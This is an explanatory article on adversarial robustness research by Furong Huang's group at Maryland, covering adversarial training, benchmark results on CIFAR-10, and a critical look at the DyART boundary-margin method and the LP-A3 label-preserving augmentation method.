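# Furong Huang's research on adversarial robustness of image classifiers

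## What adversarial robustness is, and what Huang's group has done on it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck", mostly lack it. A change too faint for a person to notice can change the answer of a neural network that is otherwise almost always right. Researchers have known this since about 2013, and most work since then has focused on changing how the networks learn.

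Furong Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, leads a group that studies adversarial robustness. The group's *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced DyART, a method that trains a classifier to keep vulnerable images away from the point where its answer changes. Another of its methods, LP-A3 (2022), generates harder training images that keep their label, and in a 2021 study the group examined which image changes a classifier should learn to ignore. Only DyART's main tests used deliberate attacks, while the other two papers mostly measure accuracy on ordinary test images rather than adversarial robustness.

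### Adversarial examples, budgets and the decision boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, list the common ways to measure the size of the change, including the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) and the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make under the chosen measure. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range.

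A classifier therefore has two accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget, and this figure can be interpreted only if the budget and the attack are stated.

There is also a geometric way to see this. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. For an image x of true class y, the logit margin is the gap between the score for the true class and the highest other score:

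$$\phi^y(x) = z^y(x) - \max_{y' \neq y} z^{y'}(x)$$

The answer is right when this gap between outputs, called the logit margin, is positive. The inputs where it is zero form the decision boundary. An image's margin is a different quantity, the distance from the image to the nearest image on that boundary.

If a correctly classified image has a margin larger than ε, no permitted change can move it across the boundary. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test images that are correctly classified with a margin larger than ε. Exact margins take too much computation to find for large networks, so researchers attack the images and count how many are still classified correctly. An attack can fail even when a successful one exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

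### Adversarial training, TRADES and AutoAttack

The standard defence is adversarial training (AT), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put in its usual form in 2017. Instead of minimising the loss (the numerical penalty for wrong answers) on the training images themselves, it minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

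Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. The inner maximum has no exact solution for a real network, so the trainer approximates it with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). One round goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and add to each a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It gives, for every pixel value, the direction that makes the classifier's error worse.
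3. Move every pixel value a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, commonly ten times.
6. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights so that the loss on them falls.

The next batch needs a new search because the updated weights have different weak spots. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use ten steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 on the total change to each pixel value. A pixel value that starts unchanged can reach that limit in four steps, and the other six allow changes of direction. They estimate that such a training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

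TRADES, a widely used variant, trains on the clean images and penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its altered version. The weight on this penalty sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as robust if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) lists them as two refined versions of PGD, an attack called FAB that looks for a nearby point on the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. Because Square Attack uses no gradients, it can expose defences that spoil the gradients an attacker follows but leave the decision boundary where it was. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack tends to be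 about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so figures from the two tests are not quite interchangeable.

### Where the CIFAR-10 benchmark stands

Most of this research reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 images held back for testing. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed a snapshot of its CIFAR-10 track at ε = 8/255, which contained 98 models published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the averages across all the models were 53.44% and 87.49%.

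Much of the improvement in the best robust accuracy came from scale and generated training data. Before 2024 the best result was about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from network size, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images. The formulas implied that the previous best network was too large and trained on too little data. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. Their largest run used 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, and reached 73.71%.

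The remaining point and a half came from a step that doesn't require a larger network. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that is inserted into a trained network just before each activation function. The operator replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average, which removes small disturbances there. The top entry applies this to a network with the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best and almost the same clean accuracy. The replaced values pass no gradient back, so it matters more than usual for this entry that one of AutoAttack's four attacks works without gradients.

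The distance to 100% may overstate how much robust accuracy can still improve. The scaling laws level off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then current. They also showed people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. On their criteria, 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled class, and some plainly showed another one. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%. This is close to where the scaling laws level off, but it is based on only three judges, all from the research team. Still, it seems likely that part of the missing robustness is due to a fault in the test, since limiting pixel changes doesn't guarantee that an image still shows its labelled class.

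Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, almost six points above the most robust model. Bunzel found that the models in the track were on average 7.59 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The comparison is approximate, because he had to substitute a related architecture for more than half of the models.

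A robust accuracy in the mid-fifties in a paper from 2020 to 2023 can't be fairly compared with 75%, because the leading models were trained with hundreds of millions of generated images and far more computation. A fair test of a new training method compares it with another method on the same network and the same data.

### Huang and the group's other work on classifiers

Huang is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. According to her university profile page, *Furong Huang*, she aims to build high-performing systems that are also "reliable, interpretable, and aligned with human values." The emphasis there is now on foundation models for robotics, which are large general-purpose models that would handle perception, planning and control across different robots. Her work has also moved from classifiers to generative models. The papers on her page at TRAILS,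 an institute for trustworthy AI, also titled *Furong Huang*, include a stress test for image watermarks, a study of when software can detect machine-written text, and an attack that corrupts a vision-language model with as few as 50 poisoned training samples.

Yuancheng Xu, then at Maryland, is the first author of the DyART paper. Xu and colleagues received funding for the work from GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and from other military, federal and corporate sources.

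One line of the group's work tries to build robustness into the network instead of training it in. A layer is orthogonal if its output always has the same Euclidean length as its input. Such a layer cannot amplify a disturbance, and a network made of layers that never amplify one comes with a guarantee. If L bounds how much the whole network can stretch a change, the classification provably holds for every change with an ℓ2 length below

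$$\frac{\text{logit margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With L = 1, for example, a logit margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of about 0.21. So in these networks, the margin does give a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

Convolutions, the sliding filters that are the main component of image networks, are hard to make exactly orthogonal. In *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, Su, Byeon and Huang (2021) moved the problem to the frequency domain, where a convolution becomes an ordinary matrix multiplication at each frequency. The layer is orthogonal if and only if each matrix preserves the length of its input, and they built such matrices from factors that a standard optimiser can train. Their layers preserved length to within about 3 parts in 100 million, compared with 3 in 10,000 for the next-best method.

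The extra precision added little robustness. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, certified accuracy was 58.68%, and two less exact designs got 59.03% and 58.83%. The benefit was in deeper networks. The new layers use less memory, so Su and colleagues could train a wider 22-layer network than the rival designs allowed, and it had the best clean accuracy in the comparison, 87.82%. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 76.46%, but a shallower network with layers that are not exactly orthogonal reached 77.14%. These figures aren't comparable with the RobustBench ones, because changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change about twelve times as large in ℓ2 norm as the 36/255 budget allows.

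The group also worked on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes the most common prediction and uses the size of the majority to calculate a guaranteed radius. These methods normally use one noise level for all images. In *Insta-RS*, Chen, Kong and colleagues (2021) proposed choosing it separately for each image because images differ in their margins. They withdrew the paper in September 2021, six months after posting it, saying they planned to rewrite the whole text and the proofs and add experiments. The abstract reports better guarantees and better clean accuracy, but neither result can be relied on because the paper and its proofs were withdrawn.

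The idea that images differ in vulnerability had already appeared in the group's work on adversarial training. The usual objective averages the loss over all images equally, as though an attacker picked targets at random. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, considered an attacker who prefers easy targets. They measure how easy a target is by a confidence gap: the probability that the network gives the true class minus the highest probability it gives any other. (They call this a margin, but it is an output quantity, not a distance.) Each adversarial example's loss then gets the weight

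$$e^{-\alpha \cdot \text{gap}}$$

so that examples the network gets wrong, where the gap is negative, count most, and confidently correct ones count least. With α = 2, an example with a gap of −0.5 weighs about seven times as much as one with a gap of +0.5. The weight enters both the PGD search and the update of the network, and the rest of the procedure stays as before.

For testing, Zeng and colleagues used the same weights to set the probability that the attacker picks a given image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255 and the attacker's α set to 2.

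| Training method | Targets picked evenly | Easy targets favoured | Easy targets favoured, weighted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.29% | 11.66% | 9.72% |
| Adversarial training, weighted | 49.53% | 13.19% | 10.81% |
| TRADES | 53.38% | 19.78% | 17.14% |
| TRADES, weighted | 54.10% | 23.62% | 19.79% |

Much of the drop from 53.38% to 19.78% is built into the measure. The altered images in both columns come from the same unweighted search, but the second column counts the misclassified ones more heavily, so it has to be lower. The comparison between rows is more informative. The weighting helps every time, by almost four points for TRADES when the attacker favours easy targets and by less than one point under the ordinary test. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the corresponding gain for TRADES was larger, from 52.15% to 66.71%.

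Xu and colleagues later objected to this way of finding vulnerable images because a bigger gap between a network's outputs does not necessarily mean that the image is further from the decision boundary. A method that weights images by the gap can therefore give more weight to the wrong ones.

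## Training a classifier so that its decision boundary moves away from vulnerable images

Xu and colleagues object to weighting images by an output gap because an image's logit margin, which is a gap between scores, differs from its margin, which is its distance from the decision boundary. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary. Even within one network, the two measures can rank images in opposite orders. If an image has a logit margin of 1 and the gap closes at a rate of 10 per unit of change in the pixels, the boundary is 0.1 away. If another image has a logit margin of 5 but the gap closes at a rate of 100, the boundary is only 0.05 away.

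Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) show in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* that ordinary training, which minimises cross-entropy, raises a lower bound on the logit margin. Their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.5% of clean images correctly, but only 32.5% under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training) instead acts on the distance from an image to the decision boundary.

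### The speed of the decision boundary

Every update of the weights shifts the decision boundary a little. Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous process in which the weights θ change over time t, and define the speed of the boundary for a correctly classified image as the rate at which the image's margin R grows. A negative speed means that the boundary is approaching the image. If x̂ is the boundary point closest to the image, the speed is

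$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \phi^y(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'(t)}{\lVert \nabla_x\, \phi^y(\hat{x}) \rVert_q}$$

The numerator is the rate at which the changing weights raise the logit margin at x̂. The denominator is the margin's steepness there, meaning how fast it can change as the pixels change. For an ℓ∞ budget, the steepness is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's derivatives with respect to the pixels, and for an ℓ2 budget it is the Euclidean length of the vector of those derivatives.

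The logit margin is zero on the boundary, so if new weights add to the margin at x̂, the boundary point closest to the image, that point must move to bring the margin back to zero. Because x̂ is the closest boundary point, the straight line from the image to x̂ is the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The boundary therefore moves away from the image by the amount added divided by the steepness of the margin at x̂. This assumes that the boundary is smooth around a single closest point.

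For example, suppose a classifier takes two input values, x₁ and x₂, and answers A when the score 3x₁ + x₂ + b is positive and B when it is negative, where b is initially 0. The steepness is 3 + 1 = 4 everywhere. A class-A point at (0.2, 0.2) has a logit margin of 0.8, so its margin is 0.8/4 = 0.2. A class-B point at (−0.1, −0.1) has a logit margin of 0.4, so its margin is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

If training raises b at a rate of 0.4, the margin of the class-A point grows at a rate of 0.4/4 = 0.1, and the margin of the class-B point shrinks at the same rate. After one unit of time, the safer class-A point has a margin of 0.3, and the more vulnerable class-B point lies on the boundary. Lowering b by 0.2 instead would have given both points a margin of 0.15.

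### Conflicting dynamics under adversarial training

Adversarial training can produce this kind of update because it adds up the losses of all the images in a batch. If a second class-A point is added at (0.2, 0.2) and the attacker can move each input value by 0.05, the attack takes 0.2 off every logit margin, leaving 0.6 for each class-A point and 0.2 for the class-B point. Under cross-entropy, each class-A point pulls b upwards with a strength of 0.35, and the class-B point pulls it downwards with 0.45. The class-B point has the strongest single pull, but the two class-A points together outweigh it, so b rises.

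Xu and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. They computed the speed of the boundary for individual images during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In two measurements, 28.8% and 29.4% of the vulnerable images, those already close to the boundary, had shrinking margins. They call this pattern conflicting dynamics and also described it in *Everyone Matters*, an earlier version of the paper.

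Adversarial training can still work well on average despite this finding. Measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) show that it increases the distance between images and the boundary and makes the boundary less curved. The speed is an instantaneous rate, so an image that loses margin in one update can regain it in the next. The 29% is therefore not the share of images that end up worse off after training.

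### How DyART works

DyART adds a cost for small margins to the ordinary loss on clean images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} L(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,\phi^{y_i}(x_i) > 0} h\big(R(x_i)\big)$$

Here n is the number of images in the batch, and λ sets the weight of the cost. The second sum covers only correctly classified images, because a misclassified image has no margin to protect. The cost function is

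$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Images further than r₀ from the boundary add nothing to the cost. Training pushes the boundary away from closer images with a strength of e^(−αR), the steepness of the cost at distance R. This push is strongest for the images closest to the boundary.

Finding the closest point on the exact boundary would take too much computation. The logit margin compares the true class with its highest-scoring rival, and the rival can change from place to place, so a search has to keep track of the boundary with every other class. Xu and colleagues replace the maximum over rivals with a smooth approximation:

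$$\phi^y_\beta(x) = z^y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{\beta z^{y'}(x)}$$

The points where this soft logit margin is zero form the soft decision boundary, and an image's distance to it is the soft margin. A larger β brings the soft boundary closer to the exact one. The soft logit margin is never larger than the exact one, so the true soft margin never exceeds the true margin. With K classes, the two logit margins differ by at most log(K − 1)/β, which is 0.44 for ten classes and β = 5.

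Training then goes as follows:

1. Train the network on clean images for a burn-in period, until it classifies enough of them correctly. At the start almost no image has a margin to work on.
2. For every correctly classified image in the next batch, search for the closest point on the soft boundary. The search adapts FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for nearby boundary points. It repeatedly replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation and moves towards the nearest point on that.
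3. Check that the search has reached the soft boundary, where the soft logit margin is zero. The speed formula doesn't hold elsewhere.
4. Measure the distance from the image to that point, and apply the cost h if it is below r₀.
5. Update the weights to reduce the clean loss and the cost together, and go back to step 2 with a new batch.

Step 5 needs the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, which shows how each weight would have to change to move the boundary away. The speed formula supplies it directly:

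$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \phi^y_\beta(\hat{x})}{\lVert \nabla_x\, \phi^y_\beta(\hat{x}) \rVert_q}$$

Once the search has found x̂, the trainer doesn't have to trace back through the steps of the search.

In the two-point example, raising b changes the total cost at a rate of

$$0.1\,\big(e^{-0.1\alpha} - e^{-0.2\alpha}\big)$$

This rate is positive for every α above 0, so the update raises the cost, and a trainer minimizing the cost would lower b instead. At α = 3 the rate is about 0.019. At α = 0 the cost is a straight line for margins below r₀, so the gain of one point cancels the loss of the other and the rate is exactly zero.

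### Other ways to favour vulnerable images

Before DyART, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) also maximised distances in input space. They estimated the margin by dividing an image's logit margin by the steepness at the image. This estimate is exact in the two-point example because the steepness is the same everywhere, but in a neural network the steepness can change a lot between the image and the boundary. *Does simple trump complex?*, a 2025 paper that compares the two methods, describes DyART's margin estimate as more accurate and notes that DyART leaves misclassified images out of the margin loss.

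According to *MMA Training* (2018), methods based on such one-step estimates had not achieved strong robustness. For each image, MMA looks for a point near the boundary and trains on it with cross-entropy. This tends to push the boundary away from the image, but cross-entropy still penalizes the classifier's outputs, whereas DyART's loss function directly includes the distance to the boundary.

Other methods keep adversarial training but change how much each image counts. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies after fewer attack steps. MAIL bases the weight on a gap between the network's outputs, as Zeng and colleagues did in 2020. Both measures indicate an image's distance from the decision boundary only indirectly. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) adds small harmful changes to the network's weights as well as to the images during training, without singling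 out vulnerable images.

Results on RobustBench give little support to weighting by attack steps. GAIRAT, trained with extra data, reached 59.64% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network ten times as wide as the basic design. On the same architecture, also with extra data, an earlier method without this weighting reached 59.53% and AWP reached 60.04%. MMA reached 41.44%, but on a much narrower network.

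### Results

On CIFAR-10 without extra data, DyART's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 54.69%, compared with 54.28% for TRADES and 53.20% for standard adversarial training. Its lead over TRADES is 41 images out of 10,000, and TRADES was ahead at the larger budgets of 12/255 and 16/255. Xu and colleagues also report that DyART was more robust than the competing methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs in 200 classes.

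AWP's published result without extra data is 56.17%, which is higher than DyART's. It comes from a separate paper and a 34-layer network, so it is weak evidence of which training method is better under the same conditions.

DyART reduced the conflict it was designed to reduce. The share of vulnerable images with shrinking margins was 15.3% under DyART, compared with 29.2% under adversarial training. Robust accuracy improved much less, by one and a half points over adversarial training.

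With 10 million generated training images, DyART reached 63.89% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10. For comparison, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used TRADES on the same architecture with images from a newer generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

| Training | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% |
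| TRADES, 400 epochs | 10 million | 91.25% | 64.19% |
| TRADES, 2,400 epochs | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |

With the same number of generated images, DyART was 2.4 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images and 0.3 points less robust. That looks like a good tradeoff compared with lowering the weight on robustness in TRADES. When Wang and colleagues did that in a test with one million generated images, clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points and robust accuracy fell by one point.

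The networks come from separate papers, though, and the training recipe strongly affects robust accuracy. The longest TRADES run in the table beat DyART by 3.4 points. The quality of the generated images also has a large effect. When Wang and colleagues cut the generator's sampling steps from 20 to 5, the images became much less realistic and robust accuracy dropped from 63.35% to 57.78%. So the comparison can't show how much of either result is due to the training method.

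The DyART model ranked 18th on RobustBench in April 2026. By then, a stronger attack had lowered the MeanSparse entry's robust accuracy to 73.10%, which left Bartoldson and colleagues' network in first place.

### Whether favouring small margins explains the gain

Xu and colleagues' ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, cast doubt on their explanation that DyART works because it prioritizes the smallest margins. With α = 0, all images closer than r₀ to the decision boundary push it away with equal strength, yet robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78%, as good as the main result of 54.69%. The difference of 0.09 points could easily be chance, since Wang and colleagues' robust accuracy varied by about 0.12 points (one standard deviation) when they repeated a training run five times.

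α matters so little here partly because the threshold is small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, r₀ = 16/255 is about 0.063. At α = 3, the slope of the cost falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold, so training still weights an image at the threshold 83% as heavily as one on the boundary.

This preference is too weak to settle many conflicts. In the example with two class-A points and one class-B point, the cost at α = 3 still falls when b rises, because the two safer points push b up with a combined strength of 1.10 while the vulnerable one pushes it down with a strength of 0.74. Only an α above about 6.9 would reverse this. On CIFAR-10, where the cost covers a much narrower range of margins, α would have to exceed 11 for one image on the boundary to outweigh two at the threshold.

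A larger α mainly affected clean accuracy and robustness to small changes. This makes sense, since it shifts effort towards images barely on the correct side of the boundary. The larger α doesn't explain the result at 8/255.

Xu and colleagues argued that DyART's cost function should curve, so that its slope is steeper for smaller margins. Fazlyab and colleagues built on this cost function, but they measured no significant improvement from the curve and used a straight line instead.

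Every version of DyART measures distances to the decision boundary directly, ignores images farther than r₀ from it, and also trains on clean images. One or more of these shared features probably accounts for most of the gain. The r₀ threshold is itself a crude way to favour vulnerable images, so the ablation doesn't completely refute the idea of prioritising them. Counting how many margins shrink in a network trained with α = 0 would test more directly whether the curved cost function reduces the conflict.

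### Computing cost and a version with guarantees

DyART is slower than adversarial training, taking 1,171 milliseconds per training step compared with 531, largely because it searches for boundary points. It is also sensitive to the burn-in period. When Xu and colleagues used a low learning rate (small weight changes at each update) during burn-in, the robust training that followed failed.

The search has another weakness. It can miss the closest boundary point and stop at one further away, which makes the margin look larger than it is. The measured distance therefore guarantees nothing. Fazlyab and colleagues replaced the search with a formula that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the margin:

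$$R(x) \;\geq\; \min_{i \neq y} \frac{z^y(x) - z^i(x)}{L_{yi}}$$

L_yi is an upper limit on how fast the gap between the scores for classes y and i can change anywhere in input space. The guarantee for orthogonal networks has the same form but uses a single limit for the whole network.

The guarantee is useful only if these limits are tight. The usual method multiplies the limits of all the layers, which greatly overestimates the total. Fazlyab and colleagues split each activation function into a straight line and a smaller remainder. They merge the straight line with the neighbouring layers and bound their combined effect more closely. Only the remainder then needs a separate limit. On their MNIST network, this reduced the average L_yi from 266 to 64. Computing a separate limit for each pair of classes also helped, giving an average of 11.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.4 when using a single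 limit for the whole network.

Their CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 64.16% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, slightly above the 63.8% of the best competing method in their comparison, which used a much larger network. Their network's clean accuracy was 74.82%, almost 13 points lower than the same architecture reached with ordinary training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method did worse than several competitors, with a certified accuracy of 17.98% against 23.4% for the best one.

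## Generating harder training images that keep their label

LP-A3 (Label-Preserving Adversarial Auto-Augment) changes the training images, whereas DyART moves the decision boundary without changing them. LP-A3 is a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, such as mirrored or cropped photographs, and gives them the original labels. Most augmentation requires someone to know in advance which changes keep the label correct. RandAugment, a popular method, applies a few operations picked at random from a fixed list, such as rotating the image or changing its contrast. This works well on ordinary photographs, but in a medical image the colour may be a measurement, so changing it could make the label wrong.

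*Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced LP-A3, which needs no preset list of transformations. For each image, it searches for a version that differs as much as possible from the original while the network stays almost as confident in the label. An adversarial attack uses a similar gradient search, but to change the network's prediction. Adversarial training caps the change to each pixel and assumes that the label still applies, whereas LP-A3 has no pixel cap and relies on the network's confidence to limit the change.

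### The principle

Yang and colleagues treat an image X as produced by its label Y and a "nuisance" N, which is everything else about the image, such as background and lighting. A network turns the image into a representation Z, the internal values from which it predicts the label. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information the image contains about the label, so that I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y). A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation contains less information about the image.

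Their main theorem sets two conditions for a good altered image X′:

$$I(X'; Y) = I(X; Y), \qquad I(X'; N) \le \kappa$$

The altered image must keep all the information about the label and at most a small amount κ about anything else. Suppose a network learns as much as it can about the label from such images, and its representation contains no information about which alteration each image received. By the theorem, this representation is sufficient and within κ of minimal. For example, if the altered copies keep the cow but scramble the field behind it, the network can't learn to recognise cows by the grass.

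The theorem assumes that every image fully determines its label, so any sufficient representation must contain at least the information in the label. The altered image contains that information plus at most κ more, and a network can't extract information that its input lacks.

Yang and colleagues also give a version without labels, in which the network learns as much as possible about the altered image. That version fails as stated. Suppose the label and the alteration are both coin flips, and the altered image shows both. A representation that records only whether the two flips match satisfies every condition, but on its own it contains no information about the label. LP-A3 always uses a label or a guessed label, so the supervised version applies to it.

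### Making the principle computable

Nobody can calculate these quantities directly for real images, so LP-A3 replaces each of them. The nuisance is unknown, so the search minimises I(X′; X), the information that the new image X′ carries about the whole original image X. This equals the information about the label plus that about the nuisance. The first condition fixes the label part, so only the nuisance part can shrink.

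The next replacement is a perceptual distance called LPIPS. The network processes both images, and LP-A3 compares the internal values they produce:

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

Here φ(x) is a list of the values from every layer, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. LP-A3 takes these values from the network it is training, so it needs no second model.

Using a large distance as a substitute for low mutual information is the loosest step in the derivation, because the first doesn't guarantee the second. A photographic negative looks very different from the original, but anyone can invert it and recover the original exactly, so it has lost no information about the nuisance. Yang and colleagues point out that the theorem allows an error of size κ, but they don't show how large the error from this substitute is.

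For the label condition, they use the network's confidence p(x), the probability it gives to the image's label. Requiring exactly equal confidence would make the search too hard, so they allow a small tolerance σ:

$$\log p(x') \ge \log p(x) - \sigma$$

With σ = 0.02, the network's confidence on the altered image must be at least e^(−0.02), or about 98%, of its confidence on the original. If the original scores 0.90, the altered image must score at least 0.882. With σ = 0.002, the other value they used, it must score at least 0.898. Because the limit is relative, an image that starts at 0.30 only has to stay above 0.294, even though the network may already score another class higher.

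Finally, a penalty replaces the hard constraint, and the search maximises

$$d(x, x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \log p(x) - \log p(x') - \sigma\big)$$

The penalty is zero within the tolerance σ. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80 with σ = 0.02, the drop in log confidence exceeds the tolerance by 0.098, and at λ = 10 the penalty offsets 0.98 units of perceptual distance.

### The training procedure

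1. Take a batch of training images and select those with the least stable predictions. The measure is a running average of how much the network's output for an image changes between training steps.
2. Freeze the network's weights and add a little random noise to a copy of each selected image.
3. Take five gradient steps on the pixels of each copy to increase the objective above. Raise λ to 10 along the way and make the steps smaller.
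4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the original batch and on the altered copies, which keep the same labels.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Yang and colleagues favour unstable images because they expect the loss to rise steeply around them, which suggests that a useful harder version is close by. In practice, they often excluded few images. They altered 90% of the images in the experiments with few labels or wrong labels, and 20%, 50% or 90% of medical images, depending on the dataset.

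The procedure doesn't check at the end whether a copy is still within the tolerance, so some copies may fall outside it. The five gradient steps also add a lot of computation. Saving the altered copies and reusing them for ten epochs (passes through the training data) reduced this computation and gave similar final accuracy.

### Where it improved accuracy

The table shows clean accuracy with and without LP-A3. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

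| Labels available | Method LP-A3 was added to | Without LP-A3 | With LP-A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 400 labels | FixMatch | 49.30% | 56.16% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | FixMatch | 74.31% | 77.11% |
| ImageNet, 10% of labels | FixMatch | 62.87% | 63.67% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% wrong | PES | 74.19% | 74.57% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% wrong | PES | 21.15% | 40.61% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% wrong | DivideMix | 31.0% | 32.55% |
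| CIFAR-10, all labels | Adversarial AutoAugment | 97.09% | 97.20% |

FixMatch learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It predicts the class of an unlabelled image from a lightly altered copy. If the prediction is confident, FixMatch uses it as a pseudo-label to train the network on a heavily altered copy. With 400 labels, or four per class, LP-A3 added almost seven points. The standard deviations over three runs were 2.45 points without LP-A3 and 1.82 with it, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

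Part of the benefit may be that the model learns in fewer steps. On ImageNet, LP-A3 was ahead by 6.8 points after 100,000 training steps, but by only 1.4 after 250,000 and 0.8 after 400,000. The CIFAR-100 runs stopped at about 262,000 steps, and longer training might have narrowed those gaps too.

DivideMix and PES are methods for training on data with many wrong labels. DivideMix treats images with suspect labels as unlabelled, and PES relies on stopping training early, before the network memorises the errors. PES's 19.5-point gain is by far the largest in the paper, but the PES baseline was unusually weak. DivideMix reached 31.0% on the same task without LP-A3, so the improvement over the better baseline is 9.6 points. In the other eleven comparisons with wrong labels, the largest gain was four points, and in one, accuracy fell slightly.

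Yang and colleagues trained two networks on each of eight datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of tiny medical images. Compared with no augmentation, RandAugment lowered accuracy in 15 of the 16 cases. On skin images, it changed the colour of the areas the classifier relied on or covered them up. LP-A3 raised accuracy in all 16 cases, but by only half a point on average. Several gains were about a tenth of a point and could come from choosing the selection ratio separately for each dataset. LP-A3 leads RandAugment on these images mostly because RandAugment lowers accuracy.

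Adversarial AutoAugment makes training harder by picking operations from a fixed list. When LP-A3 was added to it and training used all of CIFAR-10's labels, the classifier got 11 more of the 10,000 test images right, but no repeated runs were reported. *Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common CIFAR-10 training setup with the same network, a WideResNet-28-10, can hide differences between augmentation methods. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against adding LP-A3.

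LP-A3 seems most worth the extra computation when labels are very scarce or mostly wrong. It adds little when there are plenty of correct labels and a good list of augmentation operations.

### When the network misjudges the label

LP-A3 uses the network being trained to check whether an altered image still shows its class, and that network is least reliable when labels are scarce or wrong. In the experiments under those conditions, LP-A3 preserves a pseudo-label from FixMatch, DivideMix or PES rather than a known label, so if the pseudo-label is wrong, it produces a harder image with the wrong label.

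Yang and colleagues measured label preservation on CIFAR-10. LP-A3's images were further from the originals than RandAugment's, and the network still classified them well. But both measurements came from the network being trained, and the search optimises these same quantities. The results confirm that the search works, but not that a person would still see the labelled class.

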